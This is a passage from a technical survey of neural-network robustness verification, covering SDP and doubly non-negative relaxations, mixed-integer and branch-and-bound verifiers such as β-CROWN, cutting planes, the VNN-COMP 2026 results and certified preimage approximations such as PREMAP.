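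The 2026 version, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape and describes it as the set of all Wx + b, where W and b are the layer's weights and constants and x ranges over an ellipsoid from the layer before. The exact constraint requires every eigenvalue of a large matrix to be at most some number σ. Chiu and colleagues replace this with a condition on each row, which takes less computation. After a rescaling that the method also optimises, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries must be at most σ. Any matrix that meets this condition also meets the eigenvalue condition, so the bound stays valid, although it may be looser than the full SDP's. The method also lets the slopes of the lines take any value, whereas SDP-CROWN took them from α-CROWN.

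The table shows the share of images certified on five networks whose training did not limit the stretching. The last column is an upper limit on that share, because the network misclassified the remaining images or PGD found counterexamples for them.

| Network | ℓ₂ radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
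| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 53% |

The new method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image on average, compared with about 2.5 for α-CROWN. It also certified more images than verifiers that spent up to 150 seconds splitting the problem into cases. That is a large improvement for a moderate increase in running time, but these comparisons are all for ℓ₂ changes. Under ℓ∞ the allowed inputs already form a box, so the improvement may be much smaller.

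### The doubly non-negative relaxation

In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness of the 2018 SDP. They describe each ReLU by its output a and the difference a − z, where z is its input. Neither quantity can be negative, so products of these quantities can't be negative either, but the standard SDP doesn't enforce this. The doubly non-negative relaxation does, by requiring the matrix of products to have no negative entries as well as to be positive semidefinite.

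It approximates an exact convex problem. Brown and colleagues had shown in 2022 that verifying a ReLU network is equivalent to a convex problem over matrices of the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. Verification is still hard, because a convex set is useful to a verifier only if there is an efficient way to tell which points belong to it, and even checking whether a matrix has this form is NP-hard.

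Zhang, Papalia and colleagues tested their relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and its bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. As the networks became wider or deeper, the standard SDP's bounds grew looser, while theirs stayed within 0.0001 of the exact answer in most cases. They leave open whether the bounds will stay this tight on larger, trained networks.

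Computation is the harder problem, because the matrix has a row and a column for every neuron variable. In one scaling test, a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues avoid the full matrix by writing it as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than its square.

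But the new problem is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck at a point whose value is above the relaxation's minimum and therefore can't serve as a lower bound. A proof needs a separate certificate that the point is optimal. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues devised a search for such a certificate, and it never certified a suboptimal point in their tests. But the search currently requires solving an SDP as large as the one they wanted to avoid.

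Semidefinite relaxations are also provably exact in a few cases. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove exactness for a stronger relaxation of networks with one hidden layer, provided that each unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other. The shared inputs must affect both ReLUs through a single common number, and each ReLU must have unshared inputs that can switch it on or off whatever the values of the shared ones. Even the running example fails the last condition. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron shares all its inputs with every other, so the theorem has little bearing on typical classifiers.

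### Does the error grow with depth?

Looseness accumulates from layer to layer because each layer's l and u depend on the bounds before it. Papamichail and colleagues tried to measure how fast. For a fixed input, they find the largest distance between the true output and any output the triangle relaxation allows. Their worst-case error is the maximum of this distance over all allowed inputs. They report that it grows exponentially with the number of layers and linearly with the radius of the input set.

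Replacing every ReLU by its upper line turns the network into a single linear function, whose distance from the real network is a lower bound on the worst-case error. The argument for exponential growth assumes that each weight, multiplied by the slope u/(u − l) of the upper line, is at least 1 in absolute value. Most networks don't satisfy this. The random networks in the paper's own experiment have weights between −1 and 1 and slopes below 1 for unstable neurons, so any growth there must come from adding up many neurons.

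A more basic problem with the depth experiment is that Papamichail and colleagues computed the relaxation for inputs within 0.025 of the origin but measured the error on 100,000 inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1. Almost all of these inputs lie outside the set for which the relaxation is valid, so the exponential curve mostly reflects how badly the linear function fits there. The experiments on radius don't have this flaw. On two small classifiers, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average distance between the linear function and the network grew roughly in proportion to the radius. At a radius of 0.5 or more, with pixels from 0 to 1, the linear function and the network gave different labels for nearly all sampled inputs.

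None of these experiments computes a certified bound, and the worst-case error is a weak guide to how tight such a bound would be. If the relaxed margin is never more than E below the true margin at the same input, the lowest relaxed margin is at most E below the lowest true margin. A small worst-case error therefore guarantees a tight bound, but a large one doesn't imply a loose bound. In the running example at ε = 2.3, the worst error is at x = −1, where the true margin is 4 and the triangle relaxation allows 0.27, a difference of 3.73. The lowest true margin is 0.40 and the triangle's lower bound is 0.14, so the verifier loses only 0.26, about a fourteenth of the worst-case error. The large error does little harm to the proof because it occurs where the true margin is largest.

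## Combining both bounds in exact verification (2017–2026)

A relaxation that fails to prove robustness over the whole set of allowed inputs may still succeed on each half. Exact verifiers therefore split the problem into cases, relax each case, and check whether the worst point of the relaxation is a real counterexample. This splitting makes them complete. Both the restriction and the relaxation are special cases of the constraints they start from.

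### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace the OR in each unstable ReLU with a variable δ, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. With input z, output a and bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), and δ ∈ {0, 1}.

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z and a ≥ 0 gives a = z and z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, then a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z gives a = 0 and z ≤ 0. Each value of δ therefore selects one branch of the OR. Everything else in the problem is linear, so the result is a mixed-integer program, for which good commercial solvers exist.

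Fixing every δ leaves an LP over a single linear region, which is a convex restriction. If each δ is set to its ReLU's state at x₀, the region is the one that Bastani and colleagues searched in 2016.

Letting every δ take any value from 0 to 1 gives a convex relaxation. The constraints then require δ to be at least a/u and at most (z − l − a)/(−l). Such a δ exists exactly when a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. In the running example at ε = 2.4, the triangle LP returned the spurious solution x = −2 with a₂ = 1.28, where a₂ is the output of ReLU(−x − 1). This corresponds to δ = 0.92. Setting δ to 1, its value for an active ReLU, would force a₂ to its true value of 1.

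### Attacks and relaxations checked against exact answers

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to compute the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. This is the worst-case error that attacks bound from below and relaxations from above. For five networks, the solver settled every one of the 10,000 test images:

| Training | ε | PGD | Exact | Best earlier relaxation |
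|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |

The first row is Wong and Kolter's own MNIST network. In every row, the relaxation's bound is 1.4 to 8 times as far from the exact value as the attack's bound.

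The attack's figures make it look more effective than it is, though, because they include images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. At ε = 0.4, these make up 26.13% of the images. Another 22.85% have a counterexample, and PGD missed 43% of those. At ε = 0.1, it missed 11% of the corresponding images.

PGD mostly misses counterexamples when the nearest one is at a distance just under ε. Only a small part of the ball then leads PGD to a counterexample, and a random start is unlikely to land there. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its nearest counterexamples lie just inside ε. The network would then appear robust when tested with PGD, even though it isn't.

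The solver's running time depended much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Of two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, the one trained with Wong and Kolter's bound averaged 121 unstable neurons and 3.5 seconds per image, and more than 95% of the digits needed no splitting. The one trained on PGD attacks averaged 546 unstable neurons and 136 seconds per image. A residual network for CIFAR-10 had 107,496 ReLUs, but only about 1,900 were unstable, and verification took 15 seconds per image on average.

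Tight values of l and u were essential. Tjeng and colleagues first computed them with interval arithmetic, then solved LPs only for neurons that the intervals left unstable. Several earlier mixed-integer verifiers had used a symmetric range from −M to M for each neuron, where M is the larger of |l| and u. Using this symmetric range increased the average time from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

The classifier that Raghunathan and colleagues had trained with a semidefinite bound was harder to verify than the others. The solver often reached its 20-minute limit and could only place the adversarial error between 14.36% and 30.81%. The semidefinite bound proved robustness for 372 of the images on which the solver ran out of time, which lowers the upper figure to about 27.1%. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero (80% of them in the first layer and 25% in the second), the ordinary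 error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the range for the adversarial error narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers work by branch and bound, and most exact verifiers now run their own version of it. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe the procedure as a loop over a list of cases, which at first contains only one, the whole set of allowed inputs:

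1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, the case is proved, so go on to the next one.
2. Otherwise, take the input at which the relaxation predicts a violation and run the real network on it. If the answer is wrong, stop and report the counterexample.
3. If the answer is right, choose an unstable neuron and split the case in two, one with that neuron on and one with it off. Add both to the list.

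When the list is empty, the property is proved. The loop must end, because once every unstable neuron in a case has been split, the case is a single linear region, where the LP is exact.

In the running example, one split is enough. The table shows the triangle relaxation at two radii, one below and one above ρ = 2.5. The neuron to split is ReLU(−x − 1).

| ε | Case | Lowest relaxed margin | Real margin at that input | Result |
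|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | all inputs | −0.13 at x = −2 | 1 | split |
| 2.4 | ReLU off, x ≥ −1 | 0.6 at x = 2.4 | 0.6 | proved |
| 2.4 | ReLU on, x ≤ −1 | 0.2 at x = −2.4 | 0.2 | proved |
| 2.7 | all inputs | −0.92 at x = −2 | 1 | split |
| 2.7 | ReLU off, x ≥ −1 | 0.3 at x = 2.7 | 0.3 | proved |
| 2.7 | ReLU on, x ≤ −1 | −0.4 at x = −2.7 | −0.4 | counterexample |

For radii ε between 2 and 3, the lowest margins in the two halves are 3 − ε and 5 − 2ε. Both are positive for every ε below 2.5, so the split raises the certified radius from 2.35 to 2.50. The restriction gives an upper bound through an LP that finds the nearest input with 5 + 2x ≤ 0 in the region where x lies between −10 and −2. The solution is x = −2.5, so ρ is at most 2.5. This equals the lower bound, so ρ is exactly 2.5.

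At ε = 2.7, branch and bound finds a counterexample that PGD misses when started from x = 0. Branch and bound first proves that the right-hand side is safe, so it then only has to search the left.

### Choosing the neuron to split

The number of cases can double with every split, so the choice of neuron matters. Suppose that at ε = 2.4 the verifier had split ReLU(−x − 2) instead, leaving l and u unchanged for the other neuron. The relaxation reaches its lowest value at x = −2, where ReLU(−x − 2) switches. That point belongs to both halves, so the bound stays at −0.13 in each, and the verifier has two cases to solve instead of one.

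The branching rule BaBSR estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and chooses the split with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates and computes the bounds after each of those splits.

Li and colleagues instead measure how far each neuron's relaxed output is from its true output at the spurious counterexample. In the example at x = −2, the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(−x − 1) to be 1.28 instead of 1, while the output of ReLU(−x − 2) is correct, so the first neuron is the one to split. They also show that choosing the neuron with the widest input range can be a mistake. One neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. If their inputs at the spurious counterexample are 8 and 0, the relaxation is off by 1 for the wide neuron and by 2 for the narrow one.

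Finding the relaxation's exact lowest point requires solving an LP, so Li and colleagues instead minimize the linear lower bound on the margin that bound propagation already provides. They do this by setting each input coordinate to whichever end of its range makes the bound smallest. The resulting point can lead the rule to choose the wrong neuron. In the example, a lower slope of 0 gives x = −2.4, where the upper line of ReLU(−x − 1) is exact, so the rule would pick ReLU(−x − 2). On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, however, Li and colleagues report fewer cases and shorter running times than with established rules.

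A verifier can also make each split more effective by recomputing l and u for the other neurons. If ReLU(−x − 2) is on, then x ≤ −2, so ReLU(−x − 1) must be on as well. If ReLU(−x − 2) is off, the input of ReLU(−x − 1) can be at most 1 instead of 1.4. The bounds in the two halves then become 0.2 and 0.6, so the split that had seemed useless proves robustness. The α,β-CROWN verifier gained a step of this kind in 2025. Its developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that this step can more than halve the time needed to verify that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

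### Split constraints in bound propagation

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved an LP for every case. Bound propagation is much faster, but in its basic form it ignores the splits when it minimises its final linear function over the whole ball. Take the case where ReLU(−x − 2) is on, again at ε = 2.4 and without recomputing l and u. Bound propagation gives

m ≥ −1.8 − 0.83x,

which is lowest at x = 2.4, where it equals −3.8. But this case contains only inputs with x ≤ −2.

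*Beta-CROWN* fixes this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. If the neuron is on, its input z is at least 0, so subtracting βz from a lower bound can only make the bound smaller, and it stays valid. If the neuron is off, adding βz is safe for the same reason. Here z = −x − 2, so the bound becomes

m ≥ −1.8 − 0.83x + β(x + 2).

With β = 0.83, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises from −3.8 to −0.13, the same bound an LP solver would find. In a deep network, the verifier adds the extra term when backward substitution reaches the split neuron's layer. It then improves the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. For fixed l and u, the best values of α and β give exactly the LP bound.

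The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. No input has ReLU(−x − 2) on and ReLU(−x − 1) off, since that would require x ≤ −2 and x ≥ −1. With the same β for both neurons, the extra terms β(x + 2) and β(−x − 1) add up to β, so the lower bound grows without limit as β increases and the verifier can discard the case. Plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions, so branch and bound with CROWN alone is not complete.

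The practical gain came from speed, because graphics processors can bound many cases at once. On 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each, an LP-based verifier using the BaBSR rule examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and failed to finish 36% of the properties. With the same rule, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases, took 226 seconds and left 6% unfinished. With the FSB rule, it examined 208,000 cases, took 118 seconds and left 3% unfinished. The LP verifier's developers had reported its figures on other hardware, so only part of the difference is due to the algorithm.

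Many quick splits with a loose relaxation worked better than a single pass with a tight one. The next table shows the share of 200 images certified under ℓ∞ changes for three adversarially trained networks, with the average time per image. PRIMA relaxes groups of neurons jointly, and SDP-FO solves a semidefinite relaxation. The last column gives an upper limit on the share that can be certified, found by running PGD.

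| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | SDP-FO | β-CROWN with splitting | Limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv, ε = 0.3 | 1.0% | 44.5% (136 s) | 43.4% (over 20 h) | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv, ε = 2/255 | 21.5% | 38.0% (344 s) | 32.8% (over 25 h) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4, ε = 2/255 | 38.0% | 48.5% (7 s) | 47.8% (over 25 h) | 50.5% (6 s) | 57.5% |

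Splitting closed most of the gap to the attack on the MNIST network, but left 18.5% of the images undecided on CNN-B-Adv. Its advantage also depends on how changes to the input are measured, since it did not hold in the ℓ₂ experiments by Chiu and colleagues.

### Cutting planes

A split makes one neuron exact but can double the number of cases. A cutting plane adds no cases. It is a linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies and that some spurious solutions violate. In the example at ε = 2.4, with a₃ as the output of ReLU(−x − 2), one such inequality is

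4a₂ − a₃ ≤ 2.6 − (13/12)x.

The real network satisfies the inequality with equality at x = −2.4 and x = 2.4, and strictly in between. At the triangle's spurious solution, the left side is 5.13 and the right side is 4.77, so the inequality excludes that solution. With the inequality added, the margin 3 − x − (4a₂ − a₃) is at least 0.4 + x/12, which is never below 0.2 within the ball, so this one inequality proves robustness without any split.

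The joint relaxations used by k-ReLU and PRIMA consist of inequalities of this kind. In 2022, Huan Zhang and colleagues added general cutting planes to bound propagation with GCP-CROWN. A cut can be handled like a split, with its own nonnegative multiplier.

BICCOS, which Duo Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neuron 5 is on and neuron 9 is off. No counterexample can have this combination of states, so every counterexample satisfies δ₅ + (1 − δ₉) ≤ 1. The verifier can use this inequality in the remaining cases. Like the tightened bounds that Ehlers computed in 2017, such a cut holds for every counterexample but not for every allowed input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists both methods among the components of α,β-CROWN.

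### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so a benchmark with 12 tasks counts as much as one with 1,080.

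The main track had 3,373 tasks across 24 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants. The benchmarks covered image classifiers, aircraft and power-grid systems, and filters for chatbots. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters, and the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, had 138 million.

| Place | Tool | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
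| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |

α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2021 and 2025, solved 94% of the tasks. The collision-avoidance benchmark shows how far exact verification has come. It uses the 300-neuron networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, when running times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allow changes to only one pixel and others to all 150,528 input values.

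Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, which ran mostly on Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It finished 65.4 points behind the winner. One benchmark of 45 tasks on traffic-sign networks with binary weights accounted for 38.9 of those points; α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the benchmarks, but Vibecheck scored slightly higher on those seven overall, so they did not decide the result.

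### Are proofs harder than counterexamples?

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered as a baseline. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the task. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN therefore gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound and the other refinements add. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

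Two features of the competition distort these percentages. SuperSimple solved nothing on eight of the benchmarks, in some cases perhaps because it could not run the networks. And 662 of the 1,182 counterexamples came from one benchmark, SafeNLP, which tests small networks that classify sentences for chatbots. SuperSimple found all 662. The per-benchmark results make it possible to correct for both:

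| Benchmarks | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 1,182 | 1,007 (85%) | 1,982 | 544 (27%) |
| The 16 where SuperSimple solved any task | 1,087 | 1,007 (93%) | 1,607 | 544 (34%) |
| The same without SafeNLP | 425 | 345 (81%) | 1,189 | 383 (32%) |

Simple methods find most of the known counterexamples but only a minority of the known proofs, and this gap remains large in every row. Part of it comes from the choice of tasks. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out every image that plain CROWN can certify. On these two benchmarks, SuperSimple found 68 of the 71 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but none of the 266 proofs. SuperSimple would have found a larger share of the proofs if the benchmarks had included the easy images.

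Other benchmarks are biased in the opposite direction. They contain few easy counterexamples, so finding a counterexample can be as hard as proving that none exists. The vision-transformer benchmark mostly excludes images for which PGD finds a counterexample, and no tool found one there. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and Vibecheck found 39. No other tool found more than 14, and SuperSimple found none.

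There is also no way to count the counterexamples that every tool missed. α,β-CROWN left about 200 tasks unsolved, and any of them might have a counterexample. Comparing tools by the counterexamples they find can therefore make attacks look more reliable than they are. PGD looked more reliable than it was on MNIST until Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact answers.

### Where exact verification still runs out of time

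Kaulen also proposed a benchmark based on six networks trained with recent certified training methods. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 remained unsolved, and these took about 35 days of computing time.

| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
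| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

An unsolved rate of 5% is large enough to hide which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the standard CNN-7 has the higher certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. These ranges overlap, as do those for the other two pairs. Someone who compares the networks by certified accuracy alone might therefore choose the one that is easier to verify rather than the one that is more robust.

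For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these tasks, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. α,β-CROWN solved every task on VGG-16, which is far larger than these networks, so the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

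## Certified inner approximations of the safe inputs (2023–2026)

An input is safe if the network gives the right answer on it. When an exact verifier runs out of time or finds a counterexample, it doesn't show which of the allowed inputs are safe, though most of them may be. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that find a large subset of the allowed inputs and prove that every input in it is safe.

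Bastani and colleagues searched a subset of the unsafe inputs, so every point they found was an example of failure. A certified inner approximation is a subset of the safe inputs, so every point in it is guaranteed to be safe. Neither result shows whether the points outside the subset are safe.

If a subset of the allowed inputs is certified safe, every counterexample lies in the remaining inputs. An inner approximation of the safe inputs therefore gives an outer approximation of the unsafe ones, which is why relaxation can produce the inner approximation.

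### From a linear bound to a certified set

Bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the true margin over the input box. A robustness proof requires this bound to be positive on the whole box. If it is positive on only part of the box, the true margin is positive there too, so that part is certified.

In the running example, take the box from −2.5 to 2.5. Every input in it is safe except −2.5 itself, where the margin is 0. With a lower slope of 0 for ReLU(−x − 2), the bound is

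m(x) ≥ 0.2x.

This falls to −0.5 at the left end, so it does not prove robustness. But it is positive for every x above 0, which certifies 50% of the box. A method's coverage is the share of the safe inputs, by volume, that it certifies.

Splitting the box at x = −1, where ReLU(−x − 1) switches, raises the coverage. To the right of −1, the margin is exactly 3 − x, which is positive throughout. To the left, the bound is 7 + 3x, which is positive above −7/3. The certified set now runs from −7/3 to 2.5, about 97% of the box. Changing the lower slope for ReLU(−x − 2) to 1 in the left part turns the bound into 5 + 2x, which is positive for every x above −2.5, so the two pieces together cover all the safe inputs.

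The best slope for a robustness proof can be useless for coverage. On the unsplit box, a slope of 0.2 gives the constant bound m ≥ −0.4, while a slope of 0 gives a bound whose minimum is −0.5. A verifier that maximises the worst-case bound would therefore choose 0.2, even though that slope certifies no inputs and a slope of 0 certifies half the box.

### PREMAP

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it, so the safe inputs are the preimage of the right answer. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, designed an algorithm that fills a preimage from the inside. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, extended it. The algorithm works as follows:

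1. Compute a linear lower bound for each requirement on the output, such as the margin over each wrong label. The inputs in the box that make every bound nonnegative form a polytope, a convex set with flat faces.
2. Sample inputs from the box and compare the share that meets the requirements with the share that lies in the polytope. The difference estimates how much of the preimage is missing.
3. Split the region with the most missing volume in two.
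4. Compute a polytope for each half, choosing the slopes to make its volume as large as possible.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimated coverage reaches a target or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The result is a union of polytopes that do not overlap. Stopping early leaves a smaller certified set, but still a valid one.

Step 4 can't directly use the count of sampled points inside the polytope, because a tiny change in a slope usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues instead score each point with a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 as the point moves into the polytope, so that gradient ascent can enlarge the volume.

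PREMAP can split a region by halving the range of one input coordinate. It tries every coordinate and keeps the one whose split adds the most volume. In early rounds the polytopes are often empty, so every coordinate scores zero. PREMAP therefore also scores coordinates with the smooth function, which gives higher scores for polytopes that come close to the sampled points. On the control tasks, this roughly halved the average running time.

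For inputs with many coordinates, PREMAP splits on an unstable ReLU instead, choosing the one that divides the region most evenly. Branch-and-bound verifiers usually choose the neuron that most improves the worst-case bound, but that improvement may matter only in a small part of the region. PREMAP also uses β-CROWN's multipliers, so a split tightens the final bounds as well as making one neuron exact.

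When a ReLU neuron is split into on and off cases, a bound computed for the off case holds only where the neuron is off. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the border between the two cases usually bends, so a flat face cannot match it exactly. Zhang and colleagues write that any flat border between the neuron's linear lower and upper bounds will do. Such a border keeps the pieces separate, but the algorithm can then certify unsafe inputs. For example, if the margin is 1 − ReLU(z), it is always 1 in the off case, so the algorithm certifies the whole off piece. That would include an input with z = 2 that lands on the off side of the flat border, although its margin is −1.

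For a flat border to be valid, z's upper bound must be at or below zero on the off side and its lower bound must be at or above zero on the on side, which leaves a strip between them uncovered. PREMAP2, an improved version presented in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025), defines each half by the actual sign of z. This is also valid, but the pieces may no longer be polytopes.

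The table gives PREMAP's results for networks that choose a parking lot, advise pilots on avoiding another aircraft (VCAS), balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and recognise digits. The target coverage was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others.

| Task | Inputs | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS | 4 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
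| Cartpole | 4 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| MNIST, all pixels, ε = 0.07 | 784 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| MNIST, all pixels, ε = 0.09 | 784 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| MNIST, 7 × 7 patch in the corner | 49 of 784 | 7 | 86.1% | 6 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 16 of 784 | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |

In the last two rows, pixels inside the patch can take any value and the others stay fixed. The central patch has a third as many free pixels as the corner patch but is much harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect the output more and leave more neurons unstable. Without β-CROWN's multipliers, the algorithm reached only 16.5% coverage at ε = 0.09. For comparison, Matoba and Fleuret's exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds on average for the VCAS networks, which have only 21 hidden neurons.

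Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 is at least ten times faster than the original PREMAP on control tasks and completes three times as many of the non-trivial patch tasks within the time limit. It also handles convolutional networks, which have too many unstable neurons for the original.

### What a coverage figure proves

Every input in the certified set is guaranteed to be safe, but the coverage figure is estimated from samples. To prove that at least 90% of a region is safe, Zhang and colleagues compute the exact volume of the polytopes once the estimate reaches 90%. In one VCAS scenario, they found six polytopes in 5.6 seconds and proved that at least 90.8% of the region is safe. The version of this procedure printed in *PREMAP* uses only the estimate, but Zhang and colleagues still call it sound for quantitative verification, their term for proving that at least a given share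 of a region is safe.

Even a coverage estimate of 100% does not prove robustness, because the samples may miss a small part of the box that contains counterexamples. For an MNIST digit at ε = 0.04, two polytopes found in 3 seconds contained every sampled input, while α,β-CROWN reached no verdict within its 300-second limit.

Volume is also a poor guide to distance when the input has many dimensions. Shrinking a box by 1% along each of 784 coordinates removes 99.96% of its volume, so coverage mostly reflects inputs with at least one pixel close to its limit. A network could be certified on almost none of the volume and still be robust at 99% of the radius.

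### Why exact preimages are harder than verification

Verification checks whether the box contains a counterexample, so finding one settles the question, whereas an exact preimage has to account for every input. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, cite a 2023 proof by Marzari, Corsi and others that computing the exact preimage is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle when each proposed solution is easy to check. An efficient algorithm for a #P-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in #P efficiently.

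The network that encodes the 3-SAT puzzle can also be used to count the puzzle's solutions. Suppose each of its k inputs ranges from 0 to 1, and added steep ReLUs turn almost every value below one half into 0 and almost every value above it into 1. Each assignment of true and false then takes up about 1/2ᵏ of the input box. If the ReLUs are steep enough, multiplying the share of the box that the network accepts by 2ᵏ and rounding gives the number of solutions. Even if every clause has only two entries, so that a fast algorithm can find a solution, counting the solutions is still #P-hard.

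Approximate methods avoid the exact count, but they may still need an enormous number of regions. Halving the range of every coordinate once gives 2ᵈ regions for d inputs, which is 4 for the parking task, 256 for Lunarlander and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image. With ReLU splitting, the number of regions can double with each neuron, though it does not depend directly on d.

Simple shapes also fit worse as the dimension grows. For example, in the corner of a cube where the coordinates add up to at most 1, the largest axis-aligned box fills 50% of the corner in two dimensions, 22% in three and 0.04% in ten. A polytope can match the slanted face exactly, but a union of polytopes still needs more pieces wherever the safe set bends inwards or the linear bound is loose.

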